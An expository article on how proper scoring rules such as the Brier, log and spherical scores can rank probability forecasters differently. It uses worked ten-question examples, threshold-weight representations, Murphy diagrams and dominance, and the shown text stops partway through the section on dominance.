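# How Forecast Rankings Depend on the Choice of Proper Scoring Rule

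## What a proper scoring rule is and why two of them can disagree

A probability forecast puts a number on how likely an event is: a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, a 5% chance that a certain bank fails this year. It is hard to call a single forecast of this kind right or wrong, because 30% is compatible with rain and also with a dry day. So people who want to compare forecasters collect many forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and apply a scoring rule: a formula that turns one forecast and one outcome into a penalty. They average the penalties, and whoever has the lowest average ranks first. (Part of the literature uses rewards instead of penalties. The mathematics is the same with the sign flipped.)

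Much of the early work came from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the verification systems of the day tempted weather forecasters into "hedging", meaning that they issued whatever would score well instead of what they believed. He proposed a penalty, now called the Brier score, that removes this temptation. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the forecasting tournament Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, another tournament, uses the logarithmic score. Forecasters do best under either score by being honest, but the two scores can still rank the same forecasters differently.

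### Propriety

Suppose an event has true probability p and a forecaster reports x. Let y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule is *proper* if the expected penalty for reporting x = p is no higher than for any other report, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Forecasters don't know the true probability, but the same inequality applies to whatever they believe. If you believe the probability is 30%, reporting 30% minimizes the penalty you expect. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952.

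The Brier score is the squared difference (x − y)². With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − x)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the penalty is x². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain x, so nothing the forecaster reports can change it. The term (x − p)² is zero at x = p and positive everywhere else. That is the whole proof that the Brier score is strictly proper. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the figure. Rankings don't change.)

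Squaring may look like a fussy choice when the plain distance |x − y| is available. The plain distance fails, though. Its expected value is

p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x,

which is a straight line in x. If p is below one half the line slopes upward, and the lowest penalty sits at x = 0. A forecaster who believes 30% and reports 30% expects a penalty of 0.42; the same forecaster expects only 0.30 after reporting 0%. Absolute error therefore pushes everyone to round to 0 or 100%, which destroys the information the forecast was supposed to carry. Gneiting and Raftery give a similar warning about the "linear score" for forecasts of continuous quantities: it has intuitive appeal, and it encourages forecasters to exaggerate their most likely values.

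The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x). The slope of that expression is (x − p) / (x(1 − x)), which is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above p, so the only minimum is again at x = p. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which makes their average score infinite.

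The spherical score, which is less common, divides the probability given to what happened by √(x² + (1 − x)²) and subtracts the result from 1, so that a perfect forecast scores zero. Its name comes from geometry. If the forecast is drawn as an arrow with coordinates (x, 1 − x) and the truth as an arrow with coordinates (p, 1 − p), the expected penalty depends on the forecast only through the angle between the arrows, and it is lowest when they point the same way. Since each pair of coordinates sums to one, that happens only at x = p.

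There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. For example, any weighted average of the Brier and log scores, with positive weights, is strictly proper. Some familiar rules are proper but not strictly proper. A rule that gives a 1-point penalty whenever the forecast falls on the wrong side of 50% gives forecasters no reason to lie, but it scores forecasts of 51% and 99% the same.

### Ten questions and three forecasters

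Ten yes/no questions resolve, two of them yes and eight no. Forecasters A, B and C answered as follows.

| | Eight "no" questions | First "yes" question | Second "yes" question | Average Brier | Average log | Average spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% each | 90% | 1% | 0.099 | 0.479 | 0.100 |
| B | 30% each | 50% | 50% | 0.122 | 0.424 | 0.123 |
| C | 20% each | 60% | 60% | 0.064 | 0.281 | 0.057 |

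C comes first in all three columns. A ranks above B under the Brier and spherical scores but below it under the log score.

Nearly all of A's penalty comes from one question, about an event that A put at 1% and that then happened. Under the Brier score, that miss adds 0.98 points, which is close to the maximum of 1 for a single question but less than the 1.22 points B accumulates over all ten questions by making less confident forecasts. Under the log score, the miss adds 4.61 points, which exceeds B's ten-question total of 4.24 and so puts A behind B regardless of the other nine questions.

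The log ranking is also sensitive to small changes in a forecast. If A had said 2% instead of 1% on the missed question, A's average log score would have dropped to 0.410 and A would have beaten B under both rules. The same change would lower A's Brier score only from 0.099 to 0.097. Whether the difference between 1% and 2% should matter this much depends on what people use the forecasts for.

Absolute error, which is an improper rule, would rank A first with 0.117, ahead of C with 0.240 and B with 0.340. This follows from the algebra above, because A's forecasts are the closest to 0 and 100% and absolute error penalizes extreme forecasts only lightly.

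### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be good or bad in more than one way, and the scores combine these into a single number. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives the usual example: the event should happen in about 80% of the cases where the forecast was about 80%. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

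A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating between events, or discriminate well without being calibrated. Someone who says 20% on all ten questions is perfectly calibrated, since two of the ten events happened, but has no discrimination. They would score 0.160 on Brier and 0.500 on log, worse than A, B and C on both. B discriminated perfectly, giving both events that happened a higher probability than any that didn't. But B was poorly calibrated, because none of the events B put at 30% happened and all of those B put at 50% did.

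Dimitriadis and his co-authors split any average proper score into three parts. First, replace each forecast by the frequency with which events happened at that forecast value (pooling neighbouring values where necessary, so that higher forecasts never map to lower frequencies). The drop in the score is the *miscalibration*. Next, compare these corrected forecasts with a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency, here 20%. The further drop is the *discrimination*. The score of the constant forecast is the *uncertainty*, which is the same for everybody who answers the same questions. Then

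score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Applied to the ten questions, the split comes out like this:

| | Miscalibration, Brier | Discrimination, Brier | Miscalibration, log | Discrimination, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| B | 0.122 | 0.160 | 0.424 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.064 | 0.160 | 0.281 | 0.500 |

Ten questions are far too few to judge anybody's calibration, so these figures describe only this sample. Under both rules, A is better calibrated and B discriminates better, but the rankings differ because the rules weight these advantages differently. Under the Brier score, A's advantage in calibration is worth 0.112 and B's advantage in discrimination is worth 0.089, so A wins. Under the log score, the same two advantages are worth 0.259 and 0.314, so B wins. Both rules satisfy the requirement of honesty, but that requirement does not determine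 the weights.

### Why more data does not settle it

The two rules can disagree however large the sample is. If the ten questions were copied a thousand times, with the same forecasts and the same share of misses, all the averages would stay the same. A would still lead B on Brier and trail on log over ten thousand questions.

Propriety is a statement about the best possible forecast. It fixes the bottom of the penalty curve at x = p for every rule. It doesn't fix how steeply the curve rises on either side, and two forecasters who both miss p are sitting somewhere on those slopes. The Brier proof makes this concrete: the expected cost of reporting x instead of p is (x − p)², so being 10 points too high costs the same as being 10 points too low. The log and spherical scores have differently shaped curves. For an event with a true probability of 20%, the expected cost of three wrong forecasts,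 over and above the penalty for the honest 20%, is:

| Forecast | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0444 | 0.0074 |
| 30% | 0.0100 | 0.0257 | 0.0105 |
| 32% | 0.0144 | 0.0360 | 0.0156 |

If an event's true probability is 20%, forecasts of 10% and 30% have the same expected Brier score. The 30% forecast has the better expected log score, and the 10% forecast has the better expected spherical score. If the higher forecast is 32% instead of 30%, 10% is better under Brier and 32% is better under the log score. Because these are expected scores, the disagreement isn't due to sampling luck.

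*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) proved that the pattern holds for yes/no events in general. When two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the Brier score gives them the same expected penalty. Unless the true probability is exactly 50%, the log score gives the lower expected penalty to the forecast nearer 50%, and the spherical score gives it to the more confident one. The paper also showed that a forecast can be somewhat closer to the true probability than its rival, and so win on the Brier score, but lose on the log score because it errs on the confident side.

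The gap becomes extreme for rare events. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, considered a true probability of 0.1%, comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck the city. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0% has a lower expected penalty than any forecast above 0.2%. Under the log score, its expected penalty is infinite, so it ranks below every forecast strictly between 0 and 100%.

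Proper scoring rules can rank two forecasters differently even when both are honest and fairly competent. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) gives conditions under which every proper rule ranks two forecasters in the same order in expectation. One forecaster must know everything the other knows, and any models they use must be correct and free of estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the order may depend on the rule. The knowledge condition should worry tournament organisers most, since two people who read different sources will usually break it.

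Patton illustrates that condition with forecasts of an average instead of a probability, but the logic is the same. One forecaster sees a modest signal that is equally likely to point up or down. The other sees a warning that arrives 5% of the time and means a large fall. Both make perfect use of what they see, and each minimizes their expected penalty by reporting honestly, under every penalty function in the comparison. Yet which forecaster has the lower expected penalty still depends on the function.

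*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that strictly proper scoring rules may rank two forecast systems differently when neither is perfect. Waghmare and Ziegel say that proper rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data, and that this is unavoidable. "Will" is a little strong, because C's forecasts are closer than B's to the outcome on all ten questions, and no proper rule puts B ahead of C. But rankings do differ for some real forecasts, such as the solar-flare forecasts compared in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023). The Korean Space Weather Agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but lost on the log score because its average was infinite.

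Every proper scoring rule for yes/no events amounts to a weighted sum of the losses of people who act on the forecast at different probability thresholds. A's miss would have left someone who takes precautions at a 5% risk unprepared, while someone who acts only above 60% would have done better with A than with B. The Brier and log scores penalize the forecasts differently because they weight these people's losses differently.

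## Every proper rule as a weighted sum of simple decisions

Suppose a fruit grower can spend $100 to protect an orchard from frost tonight, and frost would do $500 of damage if the orchard were unprotected. If the probability of frost is p, doing nothing costs $500p on average, which is more than the $100 cost of protection when p is above 20%. That break-even probability is the grower's *decision threshold*, θ. Here it equals the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

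Compared with somebody who knew the outcome in advance, the grower loses $100 by protecting on a night without frost and $400 by failing to protect on a frosty night. The other two combinations lose nothing. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, so we can divide both by their sum, $500, to get 0.2 and 0.8, which are θ and 1 − θ. More generally, if acting needlessly loses a and failing to act when needed loses b, acting is worthwhile when p is above a/(a + b), and dividing both losses by a + b gives θ and 1 − θ.

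The *elementary score* is the loss of a user who acts whenever the forecast x is above θ:

- θ if the user acts and the event doesn't happen (x > θ, y = 0);
- 1 − θ if the user doesn't act and the event happens (x ≤ θ, y = 1);
- 0 otherwise.

This is itself a proper scoring rule. With true probability p, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)θ and not acting has an expected loss of p(1 − θ). Acting therefore changes the expected loss by θ − p, so it is better exactly when p is above θ, and an honest forecast leads the user to the better choice. The rule isn't strictly proper, and neither is the earlier 1-point penalty for being on the wrong side of 50%, which is twice the elementary score with θ = 0.5.

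### Adding up over thresholds

Different users have different thresholds. Choose a weight w(θ), zero or positive, for each one, and add up the weighted losses:

S(x, y) = ∫₀¹ w(θ) S_θ(x, y) dθ,

where S_θ is the elementary score. An honest report minimizes the expected value of every term, so it minimizes the expected value of the sum, and S is proper. If the event happens, the users who lose are the ones with thresholds at or above x, who didn't act. If it doesn't happen, the users who lose are the ones with thresholds below x, who did. So

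S(x, 1) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − θ) w(θ) dθ and S(x, 0) = ∫₀ˣ θ w(θ) dθ.

It is less obvious that *every* proper rule for yes/no events has this form. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, give a short derivation for smooth rules. The expected penalty p S(x, 1) + (1 − p) S(x, 0) has its lowest point at x = p, so its slope there is zero:

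p S′(p, 1) + (1 − p) S′(p, 0) = 0.

Rearranging gives S′(p, 0)/p = −S′(p, 1)/(1 − p), and we call this common value w(p). Then S(x, 0) has slope x w(x) and S(x, 1) has slope −(1 − x) w(x), and integrating these slopes gives back the two formulas above. The weight can't be negative, because the expected penalty has slope (x − p) w(x) at x, and a negative weight would make it fall as the report moved away from the truth.

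Buja and colleagues trace the smooth version to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and the most general one to Schervish (1989), whose theorem also covers rules that concentrate weight on a single threshold. A proper rule may also add a fixed amount that depends only on the outcome, such as an extra point for every forecaster when it rains. This amount doesn't affect rankings, so we can ignore it. The theorem also requires some mild continuity conditions, which Gneiting and Raftery list.

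The slope formula gives the loss from a wrong forecast. If the true probability is 20% and the forecast is 30%, only users with thresholds between 20% and 30% choose wrongly, and each loses θ − p on average. If the forecast is 10%, the users who choose wrongly are those with thresholds between 10% and 20%. The Brier score weights the two groups equally, the log score puts more weight on the lower group, and the spherical score puts more on the upper one, which is why the three rules ranked these two forecasts differently.

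### The convex function behind each rule

Savage (1971) arrived at the same rules from another direction. Take a convex function φ, meaning one whose graph bends upward like a bowl, and draw it between 0 and 1. For a forecast x, draw the tangent to the curve at x. The penalty is the vertical gap between the curve and that tangent at the outcome y:

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

With φ(t) = t², the gap is y² − x² − 2x(y − x) = (y − x)², which is the Brier score. The log score comes from φ(t) = t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t), and the spherical score from φ(t) = √(t² + (1 − t)²).

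The picture also shows why the rule is proper. The expected gap is the average of φ(y) minus the average height of the tangent, with both averages taken over the two outcomes using the true probability p. The average of φ(y) doesn't depend on the forecast. Because a tangent is a straight line, its average height is its height at p. The expected gap is therefore smallest for the tangent that is highest at p. No tangent to a bowl-shaped curve rises above the curve, and the tangent at p touches it there, so reporting p is optimal. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Savage called his version of the representation "figurative". They give a rigorous version and note that it covers a slightly larger class of rules than Schervish's theorem.

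The equation w(θ) = φ″(θ) links the two descriptions, so the weight on a threshold is how sharply the curve bends there. The gap between a curve and its tangent builds up from all the bending between x and y, and writing that as an integral gives Schervish's formula. The simplest case is a curve that is flat up to θ and then rises with slope 1. All its bending is in one kink, and *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) points out that its penalty is the elementary score for θ. You can think of a smooth bowl as many tiny kinks, one for each user.

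### The weights of the common rules

Taking second derivatives gives the threshold weights of the three rules:

| Threshold θ | Brier: 2 | Log: 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | Spherical: (θ² + (1 − θ)²)^(−3/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 101 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 2 | 11.1 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.83 |

All three are symmetric, so the weight at 99% is the same as at 1%. Multiplying a rule by a constant doesn't affect rankings, so only the proportions within a column matter. (Buja and colleagues list a weight of 1 for squared error, which produces half the Brier score.) Compared with a 50% threshold, a 1% threshold gets about 25 times the weight under the log score and only about a third of the weight under the spherical score.

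The log weights also explain why a 0% forecast gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. No user who relied on the forecast will have prepared, including those who would have acted on a risk of one in a million. The log weights grow so fast near zero that their total is infinite. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the same forecast is the integral of 2(1 − θ) from 0 to 1, which is 1.

The weight w(θ) reflects both how many users have a given threshold and how much each has at stake, because the elementary score has already divided each user's costs by a + b. The flat Brier weight is therefore not neutral, even though it treats all thresholds alike. In the frost problem, a + b is the size of the preventable loss. If thresholds are spread evenly and everybody faces the same loss, the weight is flat. If everybody instead pays the same price for the precaution, a user with a 1% threshold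 faces 50 times the loss of a user with a 50% threshold, and the weight is proportional to 1/θ. For low thresholds, that is nearly the log weight. Which of these populations is the natural one depends on the application.

### Where A and B trade places

The disagreement over forecasters A and B comes from how their users' losses differ across thresholds. A gave 1% to the eight events that didn't happen and to one of the two that did, and 90% to the other. A user with a threshold below 1% who follows A acts on all ten questions and is wrong eight times, for an average loss of 0.8θ. Between 1% and 90%, the user acts only on the 90% forecast and misses one event, for an average loss of 0.1(1 − θ). Above 90%, the user never acts and misses both events. B gave 30% to the events that didn't happen and 50% to the two that did, so a user who follows B with a threshold of 40%, for example, makes no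 mistakes.

| Threshold θ | Average loss following A | Average loss following B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0.8θ | 0.8θ |
| 1% to 30% | 0.1(1 − θ) | 0.8θ |
| 30% to 50% | 0.1(1 − θ) | 0 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.1(1 − θ) | 0.2(1 − θ) |
| 90% and above | 0.2(1 − θ) | 0.2(1 − θ) |

Plotting these losses against θ gives what Ehm and colleagues call a Murphy diagram. To get a forecaster's score under some rule, multiply the curve by that rule's weight and find the area underneath. With the Brier weight of 2:

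A: 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.1 × (0.99² − 0.1²) + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.099

B: 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.122

With the log weight, the factors of θ and 1 − θ cancel and leave logarithms:

A: 0.8 ln(1/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.2 ln(1/0.9) = 0.479

B: 0.8 ln(1/0.7) + 0.2 ln(1/0.5) = 0.424

These are the scores from the original table of the ten questions. The curves also break down the difference between A and B by threshold. Between 1% and 30%, A's loss falls as θ increases while B's rises, and they cross where 0.1(1 − θ) = 0.8θ, at θ = 1/9, or about 11%. The next table shows A's score minus B's, split by threshold, so a positive number means B is ahead.

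| Thresholds | Better forecaster | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 11% | B | +0.009 | +0.155 | +0.005 |
| 11% to 30% | A | −0.032 | −0.092 | −0.032 |
| 30% to 50% | B | +0.024 | +0.051 | +0.031 |
| 50% to 90% | A | −0.024 | −0.059 | −0.029 |
| All | | −0.023 | +0.055 | −0.024 |

(The spherical column doesn't quite add up because of rounding. Outside these ranges A and B are equal.)

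The reversal comes from the top row. Users with thresholds between 1% and 11% failed to act before the event that A missed when they relied on A, but acted when they relied on B's forecasts of 30% and 50%. These users account for 0.009 of the Brier comparison and 0.155 of the log comparison. Without them, A would win under all three rules. Whether A or B is better therefore depends on whether people who act on risks of a few percent will use the forecasts.

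The breakdown also shows why the log score changed so much when A's missed forecast moved from 1% to 2%. That move affects only users with thresholds between 1% and 2%, who now take precautions, and the log score gives them far more weight than the Brier score does.

### The beta family

Nothing restricts the choice to three rules. Buja and colleagues propose a family of weights with two adjustable numbers, α and β, both greater than −1:

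w(θ) = θ^(α − 1) (1 − θ)^(β − 1).

They call it the beta family, after the beta distribution, which has the same shape. Raising α takes weight away from low thresholds, and raising β takes weight away from high ones. Setting both to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to 1 gives half the Brier score. If both grow together without limit while the total weight is held fixed, the weight concentrates at 50%, and all that matters about a forecast is which side of 50% it is on. Setting both to −½ gives a rule that Buja and colleagues derived from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. This rule puts about 127 times as much weight on a 1% threshold as on a 50% threshold, a much higher ratio than the log score's.

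The ranking of A and B reverses somewhere along this line. At α = β = ½, a rule between Brier and log, A still ranks ahead, with a score of 0.140 to B's 0.154, but at α = β = 0, B ranks ahead.

If α and β differ, the rule treats the two kinds of mistake differently. When both are positive, the average threshold under the weight is α/(α + β). This is the implied penalty for a false alarm when the penalties for a false alarm and a missed event sum to one. With α = 1 and β = 3 the average is 25%, and at that threshold a missed event is penalized three times as heavily as a false alarm. The pair α = 30, β = 90 has the same average but concentrates the weight more tightly around it, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points instead of 19.

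The average can mislead on its own. For α = 1 and β = 3 the weight is (1 − θ)², which is largest at zero and declines from there, so the threshold with the most weight isn't 25%. For the log score the average isn't even defined, because the total weight is infinite. A highly concentrated weight also has a drawback. Merkle and Steyvers point out in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that the rule with α = 30 and β = 90 gives practically the same score to someone who always says 85% as to someone who always says 50%, because hardly any of its weight lies between those two numbers. They call such a rule "practically non-strict", meaning that honesty is still the unique best policy but its advantage is too small to notice.

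### From decisions back to rules

The argument also works in reverse, from decisions to rules, even for decisions more complicated than whether to act. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives a two-line proof of this result, which it describes as well known.

Any decision problem with known utilities and a best option for every probability gives a proper scoring rule. The decision maker chooses the best option for the forecast, and the forecaster's penalty is minus the resulting utility. If the true probability is p, a forecast of p leads to the best option for p, and no other forecast leads to a better one, so the penalty is proper. Conversely, any proper rule comes from a decision problem in which the options are the possible forecasts and the utility is minus the penalty. Because the rule is proper, p is a best option for somebody who believes p, and choosing it gives the original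 penalty.

The second half is a bit of a trick, since only a forecaster who is being scored has a decision problem like that. For yes/no events, though, Schervish's theorem connects it to ordinary decisions by showing that any such problem breaks into simple thresholds. Suppose a flood would cost an unprotected riverside shop $100,000. Sandbags cost $10,000 and reduce the damage to $50,000. Moving the stock costs $35,000 and prevents all damage. With flood probability p, the expected costs in thousands are 100p for doing nothing, 10 + 50p for sandbags and 35 for moving. The owner should switch to sandbags at p = 20% and to moving the stock at p = 50%.

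This three-way choice is the sum of two elementary scores, one at 20% and one at 50%, each with a weight of 50. If the owner does nothing and the flood comes, the formula gives 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.5 = 65. This matches the actual excess, since the flood costs 100 and moving the stock would have cost 35. If the owner moves the stock and no flood comes, the formula gives 50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.5 = 35, which is the money wasted. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove more generally that a rule corresponds to an agent with a finite list of options if its expected penalty under honest reporting is made of straight pieces. Each corner between two pieces is a threshold at which the agent switches options.

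All of this assumes that users take forecasts at face value. A grower with a 20% threshold who follows B protects the orchard on all eight of the "no" questions, because 30% is above 20%, and loses 0.16 per question on average. A grower who knew that none of the events B forecast at 30% would happen could leave the orchard unprotected on those questions and lose nothing. Foster and Hart show that this avoidable loss, for any decision, equals the calibration part of the forecaster's score under the rule that the decision induces. In B's case it is the whole score, because B discriminated perfectly. But the avoidable loss is calculated in hindsight, and a real user wouldn't have known to read B's forecasts that way. Proper scores measure how useful forecasts are to people who believe them, which is reasonable when readers don't know the forecaster but less so when they have worked with the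 forecaster for years.

### More than two outcomes

Many questions have more than two possible answers, such as which of five candidates will win, or whether tomorrow will be dry, rainy or snowy. Some of the theory still applies to these questions. Gneiting and Raftery state Savage's representation for any finite number of outcomes, using a convex function of the whole list of probabilities, and Foster and Hart's proof doesn't depend on the number of outcomes either. However, the simple list of elementary scores doesn't carry over to more than two outcomes.

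With two outcomes, a forecast is a point on a line, and one number describes where a user switches from one option to another. With three outcomes, a forecast is a point in a triangle, and the border between two options is a line across it. If a user bets on whichever outcome is most likely, three borders meet in the middle of the triangle, where each outcome has probability one third. No sum of two-option decisions reproduces that choice, so it must be included as a separate elementary decision. Some choices among more options also can't be split into simpler ones, and describing them takes more numbers.

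Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for four or more outcomes, no family of bounded rules that depends smoothly on a finite number of parameters is enough to build all the others as sums with positive weights. For yes/no events, one parameter is enough. Their result covers only exact construction, and they leave open whether some small family might come close enough for worst-case comparisons.

Splitting a three-way question into three yes/no questions and scoring each separately does not get around this, as a counterexample from Kleinberg and colleagues shows. In terms of weather, their forecaster predicts dry, rain or snow over a period in which each occurs a third of the time. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated for each outcome taken separately, so under any score that adds up yes/no scores for the three outcomes, this forecaster does at least as well as someone who always gives each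 outcome a probability of one third.

A user has two options. The first pays 3 if it's dry, 6 if it rains and 5 if it snows; the second pays 5, 3 and 0. Anybody relying on the long-run frequencies always picks the first option. On one day in nine, the forecaster gives probabilities of two thirds for dry weather, one third for rain and zero for snow. The second option then has the higher expected payoff, 4.33 against 4, so the user picks it, but it rains and the user gets 3 instead of 6. On all other days the forecasts also lead to the first option. The user would therefore have done better to ignore the forecaster, despite the forecaster's perfect record on each outcome separately, because the choice depended on the probabilities of dry weather and rain together, and no yes/no question covers that combination.

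## When one forecaster is better under every proper rule

For yes/no questions, every proper score is a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each decision threshold, with no negative weights. So if users do at least as well with one forecaster as with another at every threshold, that forecaster's score is at least as good under every proper rule. Ehm and colleagues call this relation *dominance*. Establishing it requires checking every threshold, because each elementary score is itself a proper rule.

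Dominance *in the sample* concerns average scores on questions that have already resolved, so it can be checked with arithmetic. Dominance *in expectation* concerns the average scores the forecasters would get over an unlimited supply of similar questions. Because this includes questions nobody has seen yet, a small sample can mislead people about it.

### Checking C against B

Forecaster C gave 20% to the eight events that didn't happen and 60% to the two that did, while B gave 30% and 50%. Ehm and colleagues show that comparing forecasters at a short list of the infinitely many thresholds is enough.

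On any one question, B's followers and C's followers act differently only if their threshold θ lies between the two forecasts. There, one group loses θ or 1 − θ and the other loses nothing, so the difference is linear in θ. The average difference over all questions is therefore piecewise linear, and it can jump only at a probability that one of the forecasters stated. If a linear piece isn't above zero at either end, it isn't above zero in between, so we only need to check the average difference at each stated probability and just below it.

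| Threshold θ | B, just below θ | C, just below θ | B, at θ | C, at θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

C's average loss is no higher than B's at any threshold, so C dominates B in the sample. Users who follow B act needlessly on eight questions if their thresholds are between 20% and 30%, and miss both events if their thresholds are between 50% and 60%. Users who follow C avoid these mistakes. The needless actions account for 0.040 of C's lead on the Brier score and the misses for 0.018. On the log score, the figures are 0.107 and 0.036. Other proper rules give different figures, but none can be negative.

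A quicker way to see this is to notice that C's forecast is closer than B's to the outcome on all ten questions. Raising a forecast when the event happens can only shrink the group of users who fail to act, and lowering one when it doesn't happen can only shrink the group who act needlessly. But a forecaster can dominate without being closer every time. Swapping two of a forecaster's forecasts between questions with the same outcome leaves the averages unchanged, even if one of them is now further from the outcome than the rival's.

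### Reading a Murphy diagram

A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average loss against the threshold, so lower is better. These are some heights for the ten questions, with a fourth forecaster who says 20% every time:

| Threshold θ | A | B | C | Always 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 15% | 0.085 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 25% | 0.075 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.150 |
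| 40% | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0.120 |
| 55% | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 75% | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 95% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If one curve never rises above another, its forecaster dominates. If two curves cross, neither forecaster dominates, and the crossing points show which users should prefer whom. The area under a curve is half the Brier score, and its height at 50% is half the share of questions on which the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. (Some authors double the elementary score to get rid of both halves.)

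The constant forecast's curve is tent-shaped and peaks at the overall frequency of events, here 20%. Where a forecaster's curve is above it, users would have done better with the constant forecast. This happens for B between 20% and 30%, and for A between 1% and 11%, although A beats the constant forecast on both the Brier and log scores. C's curve is never above the constant forecast's.

A forecast of 0% for an event that then happens keeps the curve from falling to zero at the left edge of the diagram. A forecast of 100% for an event that doesn't happen has the same effect at the right edge. Either one makes the log score infinite. If a forecaster says only 0% or 100%, the curve is a straight line, because users at every threshold act the same way. Dimitriadis and colleagues found an example among forecasts of stronger solar flares. The NICT system, which issued only 0% and 100%, had by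 far the best Brier score and the lowest curve at most thresholds, but its log score was infinite.

Their diagram also explains the disagreement over the Korean and Irish forecasts of more common flares. The Irish forecast had the lower curve at thresholds up to about 30% and the Korean one above 50%, so neither dominated the other. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecast dominated the Korean one in the sample.

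Ehm and colleagues also found dominance when they compared two sources of US recession forecasts over 186 quarters. The Survey of Professional Forecasters had a lower loss at every threshold than a statistical model that used only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The survey panel had access to news from within the quarter, which the model didn't use.

In larger groups, dominance may settle only a few comparisons. Ehm and colleagues also drew curves for ten forecasters who answered 21 questions, using artificial data designed to resemble a web survey about world events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. One of the ten had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each alone had the lowest loss at some other thresholds. One of these four was best for users with thresholds between 2% and 4%.

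### C beats A on the usual scores but does not dominate

C ranks above A under the Brier, log and spherical scores, but not under every proper rule, because their curves cross three times. The next table shows these crossings by splitting A's score minus C's by threshold. A positive number means C is ahead.

| Thresholds | Better forecaster | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 11% | C | +0.009 | +0.155 |
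| 11% to 20% | A | −0.007 | −0.026 |
| 20% to 60% | C | +0.048 | +0.110 |
| 60% to 90% | A | −0.015 | −0.041 |
| All | | +0.035 | +0.198 |

When the threshold for acting is between 1/9 and 20%, C's followers act on all ten questions and are wrong eight times, while A's followers act once, correctly, and miss one event. When it is between 60% and 90%, C's followers never act. Suppose a city cancels outdoor festivals only if the chance of a storm is above 75%. It would have held festivals during both storms if it had used C's forecasts, but during only one if it had used A's.

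These users are a minority under each of the familiar weightings, so C wins. A rule that gives them more weight reverses the order. For example, adding twice the elementary score for a 75% threshold to the Brier score gives a strictly proper rule under which A scores 0.149 and C scores 0.164. So two or three popular rules may agree only because they all give little weight to the users who would prefer the other forecaster.

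This pair also shows why we have to check the losses just below each stated probability. At exactly 20%, A's loss is 0.08 and C's is zero, so C seems better, but just below 20%, C's loss is 0.16.

### When more information guarantees dominance

The discussion so far doesn't show when we should expect one forecaster to dominate another on future questions. Take a single event with a true probability of 20%. A forecast of 30% dominates one of 40% in expectation, because the 40% forecast misleads every user whom the 30% forecast misleads, and some others. But two forecasts on opposite sides of the truth mislead different users, so neither can dominate. Even a forecast of 19% doesn't dominate one of 90%, because a user with a threshold of 19.5% should act, but would do so only if given the 90% forecast. A forecaster can still dominate on average over many events despite a few such cases, but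 dominance in expectation needs a systematic cause.

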